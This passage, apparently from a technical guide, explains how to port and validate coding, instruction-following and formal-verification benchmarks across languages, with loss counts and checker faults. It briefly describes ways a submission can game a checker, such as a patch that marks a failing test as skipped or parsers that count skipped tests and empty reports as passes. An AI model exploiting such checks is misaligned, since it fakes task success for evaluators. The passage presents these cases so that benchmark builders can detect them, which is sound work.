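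The team cut the 541 prompts to 490 before translation, mostly by removing ones that were hard to translate. A native speaker of each language then reviewed the translated prompts, and the team dropped any the reviewer marked as wrong. The number left ranged from 440 in Assamese to all 490 in Malayalam. Each language had only one reviewer, so part of that range may reflect how strict each reviewer was. To compare languages, the team used the 321 prompts that passed in all 14.

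Jayakumar and colleagues also built a second set for six instruction types that translated badly, including keywords, sentence counts and first words. They searched texts in each language for passages that already met a constraint, such as using a certain word twice, and had a language model write a prompt that the passage could plausibly answer. The passage is good evidence that the constraint is feasible and natural in that language. However, the prompts differ between languages, so they warn against comparing languages on this set.

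### An all-capitals item in Japanese

In another IFEval item on Hugging Face, the model must write a two-paragraph critique of the sentence "If the law is bad, you should not follow it". The critique must be in capital letters, with each paragraph labeled "PARAGRAPH X". The prompt doesn't mention English, but IFEval's rule for capital-letter instructions requires the answer to be in English as well as in capitals.

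If the evaluator translates the prompt into Japanese but leaves the checker unchanged, every Japanese answer fails, however good it is, even one that points out that Japanese has no capital letters. A model can pass only by answering in English, although the Japanese prompt contains no instruction to do so.

The evaluator might try to fix this by removing the English requirement. The result then depends on how the checker tests for capitals. Python's built-in `isupper` test requires at least one capital letter and no lowercase ones, and it ignores characters without case. A checker could instead accept any text that has no lowercase letters, as donaldsebleung (2016) does in the programming exercise *Is the string uppercase?*, where text with no letters at all counts as all caps. The three tests give different results for the same answers:

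| Answer | English and all capitals | `isupper` | No lowercase letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, with Japanese labels | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Japanese, with the label "PARAGRAPH" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Japanese, with "PARAGRAPH" and a speed limit in "km/h" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| English in capitals | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the second row, the answer passes `isupper` only because the translator left the label in English. In the third, mentioning a speed limit makes that answer fail. None of the Japanese results measures whether the model followed an instruction. The instruction type that counts fully capitalized words has a similar fault, because a Japanese answer without Latin letters will satisfy any upper limit on such words and fail any lower limit.

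An evaluator can drop the capitals instruction by removing either the whole item or only that instruction. Removing the whole item also discards the request for labelled paragraphs, which works in Japanese. Removing only the instruction keeps that request but makes the prompt easier, because the model has one fewer condition to meet. This matters mainly for the prompt-level score. For the instruction-level score, the evaluator can leave the capitals instruction out of the count and keep the rest.

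The all-capitals instruction could be replaced with "write only in katakana", which also restricts the answer to one set of characters. But the label "PARAGRAPH" would break that rule, so the evaluator would have to write it in katakana too. The new instruction would also be harder to follow. In tests by Dussolle and colleagues, models followed the katakana-only instruction 60.4% of the time, while their average on the English all-capitals instruction was at least 86%. The Japanese benchmark would have as many items as the English one, but its lower score would partly reflect this difference in difficulty.

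### Choosing between dropping and replacing

As with programming exercises, dropping items leaves the rest unchanged but reduces coverage. It is the safer choice when people will compare the score with the English one. Dropping the instructions about letter case loses little in Japanese, which has no capital letters.

Replacing an instruction makes sense when the new language has an equivalent convention. Japanese writers usually measure length in characters, so a character limit is a fair substitute for a word limit. The number may need adjusting, since 300 Japanese characters convey far less than 300 English words. Japanese has no equivalent of letter case. Asking for an answer in English preserves a letter-case instruction but also tests language switching, so those items need a separate score.

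Evaluators who mainly want to know how well models handle one language can write the instructions from scratch. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) did this for Brazilian Portuguese with 59 types of instruction, such as using a certain number of words that end in the diminutive "-inho". The resulting scores have no English equivalent. Dussolle and colleagues report a separate score for the instructions they added, which is probably the best arrangement for most ports because readers can compare languages on the shared instructions and still see how models handle the features of the new one.

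## Checking references and tests by running them

An item can make sense in the target language and still have a broken reference or broken tests. If the checker runs code, the evaluator can find many of these faults by testing the checker on answers already known to be right or wrong. The right answers should pass every time, and the wrong ones should fail. Items whose reference is a proof need a different check, because a program verifier replaces the tests.

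The evaluator first needs a reference in the target language. MultiPL-E's translators don't produce one, so a programmer has to write it, or correct one that a model has drafted, as Dau and colleagues did for COBOL. Keeping only the items that some model solves avoids this work but favors easy items.

HumanEval's problem 23, which asks for the length of a string, shows how the check works in Rust. The reference counts characters and passes the three translated tests. A wrong answer that always returns 0 fails. But a function that uses Rust's built-in `len`, which counts bytes, also passes, because every letter in the tests is one byte. For "é" it would return 2, while Python's `len` returns 1. Tests that were good enough for Python miss a mistake that a Rust programmer could easily make. The evaluator can add a test with "é", and should then state in the prompt that length means characters.

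### Repeating the runs

One passing run is weak evidence if the result depends on timing, random numbers or a network connection. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find and fix bugs in software projects, ran each task's hidden tests ten times with the reference fix in place and excluded the task if any test failed in any run. Ten runs reliably catch only tests that fail often. A test that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of passing all ten runs, and a test that fails one time in twenty has a 60% chance.

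Some tests are stable only under particular conditions. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast repaired code runs, removed 87 tasks that were not repeatable. Some tests relied on outside services that no longer responded. Others failed when run alone because they needed state that earlier tests in the same file had set up. Measuring speed requires stricter repeatability than scoring correctness, so an evaluation that scores only correctness could have kept some of the 87.

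### Running wrong answers

The simplest wrong answer is an empty function or, for a repair task, the unfixed code. If that answer passes the tests, they don't check whether the task was done. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports this fault in some Java repair tasks, where the developers' tests passed both before and after the fix.

Some wrong answers should be designed to exploit the checker. *BenchMeUp* (2026), which presents a system for building software benchmarks from written specifications, gives the example of a patch (a change to the code) that marks a test as skipped. The check accepts the patch because no failing test remains.

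Testing the evaluator also requires near misses, such as the byte count in Rust, and correct answers that look different from the reference. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study whether AI agents can write checkers, using 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid trial answers for 222 tasks. Without valid answers that differ from the reference, a checker that accepts only the reference would appear to make no mistakes.

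They also tested the trial answers through mutation testing, which meant removing or weakening one part of a checker at a time and requiring at least one trial answer to get a different result. If no result changes, the trial answers don't test that part of the checker. All 1,410 alterations changed at least one result. Yin and colleagues point out that agreement between a checker and the labeled trial answers doesn't prove the checker right, since the person who labeled them may have misread the task in the same way.

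### Finding out why a reference fails

When a reference fails in the target language, the evaluator can run the original reference against the original tests on the same machine. If the original passes, the evaluator can usually narrow down the cause by comparing the two programs' outputs on the failing input.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The original reference fails its own tests | Wrong original, or a changed environment | Repair if the prompt settles the right answer, otherwise exclude |
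| The original passes, but the new reference gives a different value | Translation error in the reference or the tests | Repair |
| Both references give acceptable answers, but the checker rejects one | Faulty checker | Repair the checker and rerun every item that uses it |
| The result changes between runs, machines or time limits | Environment or time limit | Repair, or exclude if the item needs something that no longer exists |

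A translation error may require changing the prompt as well as the reference. In the rounding item described earlier, a C++ reference passes once it follows Python's rule, but models will keep failing unless the prompt explains how to round halves.

Environment faults often appear long after a benchmark's release. SWE-bench Verified has 500 repair tasks from Python projects, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results for only the 484 that validated on Epoch's own infrastructure. The other 16 may work elsewhere. *BenchMeUp* traces some of its broken tasks to build files that had disappeared and to incompatible versions of pip, Python's package installer.

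These losses can be much larger in some languages than in others. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) planned to run two models on 500 repair tasks, 125 in each of four languages. Checking that the reference patches were still valid cut the planned 1,000 model-task pairs to 617. Of the 125 TypeScript tasks, only 25 remained for one model and 37 for the other.

Time limits need adjusting when items are ported to a new language, because a limit that suits a C++ program may stop a correct Python one. Running the reference solution without a limit shows whether time is the problem. *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of code optimization in six languages, times a baseline solution for each task and sets the limit to a multiple of that time, within a fixed minimum and maximum.

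Repairing an item is better than excluding it whenever the prompt makes the right answer clear. Exclusion makes sense when nobody can determine the right answer. If the evaluator runs out of time before finding the cause, the item is unverifiable.

The evaluator should record the reason for each failure as it happens, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. *ArkEval* (2026), a benchmark of 502 repair tasks in Huawei's language ArkTS, omits the number of items lost at each intermediate stage because these losses can't be counted reliably from the original list of candidates.

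### Forty-five tasks with faulty checkers or answers

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from several existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, and BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions with the right arguments. They excluded 45 of the tasks after confirming faults in the original materials.

| Source | Tasks excluded | Fault |
|---|---|---|
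| Terminal-Bench | 35 | The program that reads test results counts skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | A browser that crashes or times out counts as passing a safety check |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | The same answer passes in one run and fails in another |
| BFCL | 5 | The answer key conflicts with the rules on leaving out default arguments |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | The checker misreads test output and gives full marks to an empty report |

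The largest group comes from one mistake in how Terminal-Bench read the output of pytest, a Python testing tool. The benchmark's parser counted skipped tests and expected failures as passes. Yin and colleagues reanalyzed saved test output and found false passes in all 35 tasks. Running the reference solution would not have exposed the mistake, because a correct answer passes anyway.

In the three SWE-bench tasks, the parser mistook the characters "<-" in the test output for a test result. A separate bug gave full credit when the list of test results was empty, so an answer that changed nothing could pass.

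Only five of the 45 exclusions involve wrong reference answers. Nearly all the rest come from checkers, and a corrected parser might have saved most of the 35. Yin and colleagues repaired faults in their own software without dropping tasks, but they excluded tasks with faults in the source. This removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, and a whole kind of work with them. Someone porting a benchmark should normally fix a shared parser and run everything again.

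### When exact comparison rejects correct output

Many checkers compare a program's printed output with one expected text. Even a correct reference can fail this check when it is ported to another language. Python prints the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, while C++ prints 0.3 by default. Other problems have several right answers, such as different valid routes through a maze.

To measure how often exact comparison is unsuitable, *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to classify 34,757 Python problems. The model classified 14.57% of them, about 5,060, as needing a *special judge*, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given problem. Of these, 78% allow several valid outputs and 22% need a tolerance for decimals. When Zheng and colleagues checked the reference solutions by exact comparison, 59.01% failed.

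The 14.57% figure depends on one model's judgment. In a later experiment, Zheng and colleagues used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on about 26,000 problems from the same collection that had at least five tests each, and it picked out about 2,800 (11%). For 1,200 of those, the reference failed exact comparison but passed a special judge. Both percentages suggest that exact comparison is wrong for at least a tenth of this collection, which is enough to distort a score.

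Models can also write the special judges. Before using a judge, Zheng and colleagues required it to accept a known correct answer and reject an empty or wrong one. They then tested judges written by four models on 529 submissions of known correctness for 27 difficult problems. The judges accepted 90–96% of the correct submissions and rejected 84–89% of the wrong ones. A special judge therefore accepts correct answers that exact comparison would reject, but it also accepts some wrong ones, which exact comparison rarely does. The evaluator can limit these errors by keeping exact comparison wherever it works.

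The models that Yin and colleagues tested had the opposite weakness and wrote checkers that were too strict. The best model in their main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected 94.6% of invalid answers but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. In the detailed records of nine models, at least 88% of the wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every answer. Running the reference once would catch those checkers. The other faulty checkers are harder to find because they may accept the reference and still reject other valid answers.

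### Repair tasks in seven languages

Exercises such as HumanEval's involve one function, while in a repository-level benchmark the model works on a whole software project. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 reported problems from 12 Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch. The patch must pass tests that failed before the developers' own fix, without breaking tests that already passed.

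Translating a large project into Rust to port one task is impractical, so evaluators reuse the benchmark's method to collect new tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, does this for Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The team looked for fixes that were linked to a reported problem, had been accepted into the project and included changes to the tests. They then built a separate software environment for each fix and discarded the fixes whose environments they couldn't get to work.

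For each remaining fix, they ran the project's full test suite three times: on the old code, with the new tests added, and with both the new tests and the fix. They discarded the task if any test passed in the second run and failed in the third, since the fix might have broken something. They also required at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. They removed tasks with odd sequences of results, such as a test that passes in the first run, is missing from the second and fails in the third.

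The team recorded skipped and missing tests as separate results, which SWE-bench did not. This matters in compiled languages such as C++, where a new test that calls a function the old code lacks can stop the whole test program from compiling, so its tests are missing instead of failing. The 55 tasks from one C++ library, nlohmann/json, have on average 42.9 tests that go from missing to passing and 0.0 that go from failing to passing. The team's rule, read literally, would have excluded those tasks, so they apparently counted a missing test as a failure. An evaluator who copied the rule from Python without this change could lose most of the C++ tasks.

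This filter left 2,456 tasks. The team then hired 68 annotators with experience in the relevant languages, and two of them reviewed each task. The review removed another 824 tasks, a third of the total, and left 1,632. The losses ranged from 18% in Java to 43% in TypeScript.

The annotators failed 662 of the 824 tasks for tests that covered the problem poorly, 122 for unclear descriptions, and 72 for other serious faults. A few tasks failed on two counts. All 824 had passed the execution filter. Running a reference shows that the tests respond to the fix, but not whether they check the right behavior.

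### Tests that reject correct fixes

A test can also have the opposite fault and check too much. Running the reference won't reveal this either, because developers usually write tests to match their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this fault contributed to the company's decision to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

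OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the company kept 500. It later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. This audit, mentioned earlier, found serious flaws in more than half of those tasks.

In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required solutions to match details of the developers' solution. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers added in their fix. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run.

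In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One of these tasks comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where a single fix resolved three reported problems. The task description covers only one of these problems, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The remaining seven flawed tasks had other problems, which brings the total to 82. That is 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Three expert reviews per task had not caught these faults.

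OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Overly strict tests were again among the main causes.

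### Comparing the reference with independent answers

Having someone solve the item from the prompt alone can expose such faults. For the pyreverse task, that person would probably choose another function name, and the failed import would reveal the fault.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes an automatic version of this check. The system makes existing programming problems harder, so it can't rely on the old references. For each new problem, it compares three answers to the example inputs. The first comes from the new problem's reference. The second comes from a brute-force solver, a slow but simple program that a model writes from the problem statement alone. The third comes from an *oracle*, a model that is also given only the statement but works out the output directly, without writing a program.

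If all three agree, the problem passes this stage. Otherwise, the system repairs the reference, the brute-force solver or the problem statement. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each pattern.

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The reference differs from the other two | The reference is wrong, or the statement leaves out a rule that the reference follows |
| The brute-force solver differs from the other two | The solver has a bug |
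| The oracle differs from the other two | The oracle made a mistake in working out the answer |
| All three differ | The statement is ambiguous, or several parts are wrong |

A majority vote would sometimes identify the wrong fault. In the C++ rounding item, a reference that follows Python's rounding rule returns 996. The solver and the oracle, which are given only the instruction "round to the nearest integer", may both return 997. The vote would then reject the reference, but the fault is that the instruction doesn't specify how to round halves.

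After the examples agree, *BenchEvolver* also runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests and uses any differences to guide repairs. It rejects a problem that still fails after three repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 90–98% of the accepted problems valid, depending on which model had written them, so some faults survive the check. One likely reason is that a single model can misread a problem statement the same way each time, so a port should use different models or people for the separate answers.

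Scientific programming tasks rarely have a brute-force solution, so the system has a model try to solve each task from its statement up to three times and runs each solution on the tests. If no attempt passes at least half the tests, the system treats the statement as incomplete and revises it. This low threshold can catch a convention missing from the statement, but passing it doesn't show that the science is right.

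The brute-force solver also tends to run out of time on large inputs. *BenchEvolver* treats this as a limit of the solver and doesn't count it against the problem, so the largest tests get no independent check. This matters in a port because fixed-size integers overflow mainly on large inputs. An evaluator porting from Python can check these tests by running the original reference on them.

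## Porting tasks to program verifiers and proof assistants

In program verifiers and proof assistants, a checked reference includes a proof, and ports that require one tend to lose many more items than ports that don't. Bursuc and colleagues ported only HumanEval's specifications to Dafny, and 162 of the 164 problems passed their checks. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (2025) describes a Dafny port with complete programs for 132 problems, which several people wrote by hand over several weeks. A partly automatic conversion to Nagini, a Python verifier, covers 106, and a similar project for Verus had reached 55.

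These counts reflect both the limits of the tools and unfinished work. Nagini is less expressive than Dafny, while the Verus project was still growing. It had 49 programs when Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) copied it for *AlphaVerus* in November 2024.

### Why proofs cost items

The task in LeetCode problem 34 is to return the first and last positions of a target value in a sorted list. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to show what Verus needs. The Rust code finds the first position by binary search, repeatedly halving the range between two markers, `lo` and `hi`. To test this code, an evaluator only has to run it on some lists.

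To verify the search in Verus, the programmer must write a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the first pass and after every pass, because the number of passes isn't known in advance. Here the invariant is that every element before `lo` is smaller than the target, and every element from `hi` onward is at least as large as the target. When `lo` and `hi` meet, they are therefore at the first position where the target could be. The programmer also states that the distance between `lo` and `hi` shrinks on every pass, which Verus uses to prove that the loop ends.

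The proof is usually longer than the program. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, the median problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, and the longest proof has 1,769 lines.

Verus also requires a proof that Rust's fixed-size integers never overflow, which Dafny doesn't need because its integers have no size limit. Suppose a function adds up to 100,000 numbers, each between zero and a billion. The total can reach 100 trillion, which fits in a 64-bit integer but not in a 32-bit one. In ordinary Rust, the programmer would just choose the 64-bit type. For Verus, the programmer must also add an invariant that the total after i numbers is at most i billion, because inside the loop Verus can use only what the invariant states. The Dafny proof has no such invariant, so a faithful translation of it fails in Verus.

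Aggarwal and colleagues name these overflow checks and the differences in language features and data types as the two main obstacles to translating Dafny programs into Verus. Their system sampled up to 256 translations of each program with Llama 3.1 70B, then tried to repair the failures. It translated about 45% of 562 programs, a rate that reflects the abilities of a 2024 model at least as much as the difficulty of Verus.

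*AlgoVeri* (2026) is a benchmark of classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. It attributes a "syntax barrier" to Dafny and Verus, where the model has to write annotations in the right form, and a "search barrier" to Lean, where the model has to find the proof steps itself.

A correct program can stay unproved in any of these tools. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes AI agents that try to prove Python programs correct with Dafny. The agents proved 72 of 103 correct reference programs. In one group of 25 programs, they proved 11 of the 15 that don't manipulate strings directly but only 4 of the 10 that do. An evaluator who kept only the proved programs would have had a benchmark with few string tasks, although nothing was wrong with the tasks removed.

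A proof doesn't fully replace the tests, either. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that writes verified Dafny programs for contest problems. The agent produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy problems, but when the researchers compiled them to Python and ran the original tests, only 32 passed. The other 43 ran out of time or memory. This is probably partly because compiled Python is slow, but a specification that covers only the result doesn't limit the running time. Xie and colleagues therefore also required that the contest site accept each reference program.

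### How Verus-Bench arrived at 150 tasks

Lorch, Lu and colleagues (2024) built Verus-Bench to evaluate *AutoVerus*, their system for proving Rust programs correct. Each item supplies a finished program and its specification, and the model must add the proof annotations, such as invariants.

Most of the items came from three existing collections: a set of 153 MBPP exercises in Dafny, 39 translated programs from CloverBench (a small benchmark of verified programs), and Diffy, a set of 69 programs that work on arrays. Another 23 programs came from other places.

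| Source | Candidates | Trivial | Features that Verus handles poorly | Other reasons | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP in Dafny | 153 | 67 | 8 | 0 | 78 |
| CloverBench | 39 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Diffy | 69 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
| Other sources | – | – | – | – | 23 |
| Total | 261 | 88 | 39 | 7 | 150 |

The 8 MBPP exercises in the fourth column use features such as floating-point numbers and strings. The 31 Diffy programs need non-linear arithmetic, where variables are multiplied by each other. Automatic solvers are unreliable on such formulas, and no algorithm can decide all of them for whole numbers. A person can often supply the missing proof steps by hand, so most of these programs are probably hard to verify in Verus but not impossible.

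The seven other exclusions come from CloverBench. Three programs failed in the latest version of Verus, presumably because Verus had changed since they were translated. Updating the code might have made them usable. The other four had weaker specifications than variants of the same programs already in the set, so keeping them would have counted nearly the same task twice.

Unsupported features therefore account for a minority of the losses. Of the 134 programs that Lorch and colleagues excluded, 88 were trivial.

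### When an item is trivial

Removing the trivial items was sensible because a model only has to write the proof for a Verus-Bench item. If Lorch and colleagues had kept all 88, a model that returned every program unchanged would have scored 37% (88 of 238).

Programs that verify with an empty proof could still be good items in a benchmark that also asks for the code, because the model has to write the program. Bursuc and colleagues deleted the program bodies from DafnyBench, a collection of 782 verified Dafny programs, so the model has to write both the code and the proof. An evaluator should therefore decide what the model has to produce before testing for triviality.

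Whether a program is trivial also depends on the tool. Aggarwal and colleagues removed 220 of the 782 DafnyBench programs because Dafny verified them without annotations, then translated the rest into Verus. But a program that needs no annotations in Dafny may need an overflow proof in Verus, so an evaluator who wants non-trivial Verus items has to run the check in Verus.

The best measurement of this effect comes from mathematics. miniF2F is a set of 488 school-level and competition problems that researchers have stated in several proof languages. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) reports that, with no help from a model, Dafny proved 95 of the 244 test problems with an empty proof, and Lean's strongest automatic tactic, `grind`, proved 79.

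| Test problems proved without a model | Number |
|---|---|
| By both tools | 67 |
| Only by Dafny | 28 |
| Only by Lean's `grind` | 12 |
| By neither | 137 |

The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad is one of the 95 items that are trivial in Dafny, but its proof in Lean is substantial. If the evaluators had removed the trivial items separately in each language, the Dafny set would have had 149 problems and the Lean set 165, with only 137 in both.

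They instead kept all 244 problems, reported the empty-proof result as a baseline, and then measured how many of the remaining problems the models could solve. This seems better than deleting the trivial items, because the list of them changes whenever the solver improves. The baseline is meaningful only alongside its settings, which here were Dafny 4.11.0, a 30-second limit and four attempts per problem.

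### How VeriContest went from 3,654 problems to 1,006

Xie and colleagues wanted a specification, Rust code and a Verus proof for each contest problem. Four experts first wrote all three by hand for 91 problems. The team then gave these as examples to an AI coding agent, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, which drafted the rest.

Some problems were never examined. Of LeetCode's 3,862 problems, 3,106 remained after leaving out those for paying members. On Codeforces, the team set a maximum difficulty rating of 1,900, which left 6,062 candidates, but screened only 548 of them within its budget. The other 5,514 were not screened, so they don't belong in an exclusion rate.

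In the screening stage, the agent checked each problem's description and metadata for features that Verus doesn't support. It also consulted five top-rated user solutions to judge whether the part of Rust that Verus supports was enough to solve the problem. The team discarded any problem that failed either check.

For each problem that passed, the agent wrote the specification and the code, then tried to prove the code correct, using Verus's error messages to repair failed proofs. The team ran Verus with an option that rejects shortcuts such as `assume` statements, which make the verifier accept a claim without proof. If the agent hadn't succeeded after 20 minutes, an expert gave it advice or finished the proof by hand. If there was still no proof after another 20 minutes, the team dropped the problem.

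| Stage | LeetCode | Codeforces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 3,106 | 548 | 3,654 |
| Excluded by screening | 2,153 | 141 | 2,294 |
| Attempted | 953 | 407 | 1,360 |
| Not verified within the budget | 231 | 123 | 354 |
| Kept | 722 | 284 | 1,006 |

The final 1,006 problems include the 91 handwritten ones, which had no 40-minute limit. Without them, the failure rate among attempted problems rises from 26% to 28%.

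Xie and colleagues also sorted the losses by reason:

| Stage | Reason | Problems | Share of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Unsupported features | 1,019 | 44.4% |
| Screening | Complex data structures | 897 | 39.1% |
| Screening | SQL, shell or concurrency tasks | 200 | 8.7% |
| Screening | LeetCode hidden structures | 178 | 7.8% |
| Verification | Proofs that a greedy or dynamic-programming answer is optimal | 159 | 44.9% |
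| Verification | Complex data structures | 95 | 26.8% |
| Verification | Mathematics and number theory | 82 | 23.2% |
| Verification | Matrix reasoning | 18 | 5.1% |

Some of the screening exclusions are beyond dispute. A task that asks for an SQL query has no counterpart in a Rust function.

The 897 exclusions for complex data structures are less certain. One such structure is a priority queue, which gives quick access to the smallest or largest item. Popular solutions use it because most languages provide one, but a programmer can often use a plain array and a slower search instead. The contest site also had to accept the program as fast enough, so a slower version wouldn't always have qualified. Still, five popular solutions reflect what programmers find convenient, so they don't prove that the task is infeasible in Verus.

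The screening also made the opposite mistake, letting through 95 problems whose data structures later caused the proof attempts to fail. The proof attempts revealed these errors, but problems that the agent had wrongly excluded were never rechecked. Attempting a random sample of the excluded problems would have shown how common wrongful exclusions were.

The largest group of verification failures involves optimality. A greedy program makes the best-looking choice at each step, such as always taking the meeting that ends first, while dynamic programming builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Both kinds of program can be short and easy to test. But if the specification requires the best possible answer, the proof has to show that no other combination of choices could do better, including combinations the program never tries.

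### Time limits favor easy problems

The screening and the time limit both removed hard problems more often than easy ones. LeetCode labels 23.7% of the problems "Hard". Their share fell to 16.3% after screening and to 8.4% in the final benchmark (61 of 722). Combining the percentages after screening with the final counts gives the success rate of the proof attempts at each level:

| Difficulty | Attempted (approximate) | Kept | Share kept |
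|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 383 | 359 | 94% |
| LeetCode Medium | 415 | 302 | 73% |
| LeetCode Hard | 155 | 61 | 39% |
| Codeforces 800–1000 | 173 | 158 | 91% |
| Codeforces 1100–1300 | 115 | 72 | 63% |
| Codeforces 1400–1900 | 119 | 54 | 45% |

Every problem had the same 40-minute limit, but this removed 6% of the easy LeetCode problems and 61% of the hard ones. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their process favors problems that fit Verus and have attainable proofs. They aimed for problems that were challenging but still feasible to verify, which is a reasonable goal for a first version. But the benchmark therefore consists of contest problems that an agent and an expert could verify quickly in 2026, and its results are less informative about contest problems in general.

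### What a failed proof attempt means

Problems labeled "unverifiable" have only gone unverified so far, so the label should include the tools used and the time spent. The 354 problems that Xie and colleagues dropped at this stage would be labeled "not verified in 40 minutes by GPT-5.3-Codex and an expert".

Their own model tests show how misleading a short attempt can be. They gave GPT-5.5 the code and specification for 200 of the finished problems and asked for the proof. All of these problems have known proofs, so no failure was due to an unprovable problem. GPT-5.5 had proved 14.5% of them after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten. An evaluator who relied on this model alone would have rejected 171 valid items after one round and 103 after ten. The success rate was still rising at the tenth round, which added 1.5 percentage points.

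Better tools also keep some items from being dropped. An early proof-writing system, dafny-annotator, proved 50.6% of the DafnyBench programs. According to *AxDafny*, its agent now proves 725 of the 782, or 92.7%.

Some items, however, can't be proved as written, no matter how long the search runs. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 such problems in the Lean version of miniF2F. Their statements need to be corrected. A proof search alone can't distinguish them from hard problems, because it times out on both.

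Searching for a counterexample can sometimes separate them. The agents in *Neuro-Formal Verification* also tried to prove that programs violate their specifications. They succeeded for 47 of 103 deliberately broken programs, but also for 6 of the 103 programs labeled correct. For HumanEval problem 64, the cause was a missing precondition that the text is plain ASCII. Such a result means the item needs repair. An item with neither a proof nor a refutation stays unverified.

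When an item runs out of time, the evaluator should keep it along with the failed proof and the name and version of every tool. It also helps to give a random sample of the failures much more time, which takes less compute than raising the limit for all of them. For VeriContest, the evaluator could allow a full day for each of 35 problems, about a tenth of the 354. If 20 of them were provable, the evaluator would know that the limit had mostly removed valid items.

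### Keeping items without a reference proof

Many benchmarks avoid the time limit by not requiring a reference proof. The evaluator translates only the specification or theorem, checks that the tool can read it, and leaves the proof to the models. This keeps far more items but, as with MultiPL-E's translations, doesn't show that each can be solved.

The largest example is the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. They collected specifications from existing benchmarks and software documentation, and used language models to translate them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They generated 12,504 tasks and kept 10,868 for their experiments after compiling, formatting and quality checks.

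| Language | Generated | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 695 (23%) |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 168 (7%) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 773 (11%) |
| Total | 12,504 | 10,868 | 1,636 (13%) |

The counts suggest that most Verus tasks came from Dafny versions that had already passed the checks, which may be why Verus appears to lose the fewest tasks. For APPS, a large set of Python problems, the team generated 883 Dafny tasks and kept 677. It then generated 677 Verus tasks and kept 536. The Verus step lost 21% of its tasks, but the two steps together lost 39% of the original 883. An evaluator who translates in stages should count losses from the original list.

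Most of the removed tasks come from a few sources. Filtering removed 709 of the 4,715 tasks in FVAPPS, a set of programming problems in Lean, and 486 of the 929 Dafny tasks from DafnyBench.

Bursuc and colleagues also published the removed tasks because other researchers might want them, for example to train models to repair specifications. Their repository has a "tasks" folder for each language, with specifications that compile, and an "issues" folder with those that don't. Other researchers can therefore check the exclusions and restore a task once somebody fixes it.

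The team's automatic checks flagged 150 of the 440 Verus tasks from DafnyBench for problems with *ghost types* (types, such as integers without a size limit, that exist only in specifications). The team kept these tasks and recorded the problems in each task's metadata, so anyone who reuses the benchmark can apply a stricter filter.

### CLEVER's three missing problems

Thakur and colleagues also kept nearly every problem when they ported HumanEval to Lean. They wrote specifications for 161 of the 164 by hand. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 minutes for a colleague to review.

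Two of the missing problems, 22 and 137, rely on Python's `Any` type. In problem 22, the function receives a list of arbitrary values and returns only the integers. In Lean, the values would need labels that identify their types, which would give away most of the answer. In problem 137, the function returns the larger of two values, each an integer, a decimal or a number written as text. Excluding problem 137 is more debatable, because a union type like the one Thakur and colleagues used for problem 129 might have worked.

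The third, problem 162, asks for the MD5 hash of a string, a fixed-length code that a standard procedure computes from the text. Thakur and colleagues couldn't find a popular hashing library for Lean, so they would have had to define MD5 themselves. But even with a library, a specification of MD5 has to describe the whole calculation, so a model could copy it as the program. They try to prevent such copying throughout the benchmark by writing specifications that Lean can't execute.

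They put more work into problem 160, where the Python solution builds an arithmetic expression as text and evaluates it with `eval`. Lean has no equivalent of `eval`, so they defined the meaning of such expressions from scratch. This took several layers of definitions, but it kept an item that a translation program would have dropped.

Thakur and colleagues wrote correctness proofs for a small random sample of the 161 problems. The proofs ranged from 10 lines for problem 17 to 225 lines for problem 0. The sample is good evidence that typical items are feasible, but it doesn't show that unusual ones are, such as the search for prime Fibonacci numbers.

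### What the libraries contain

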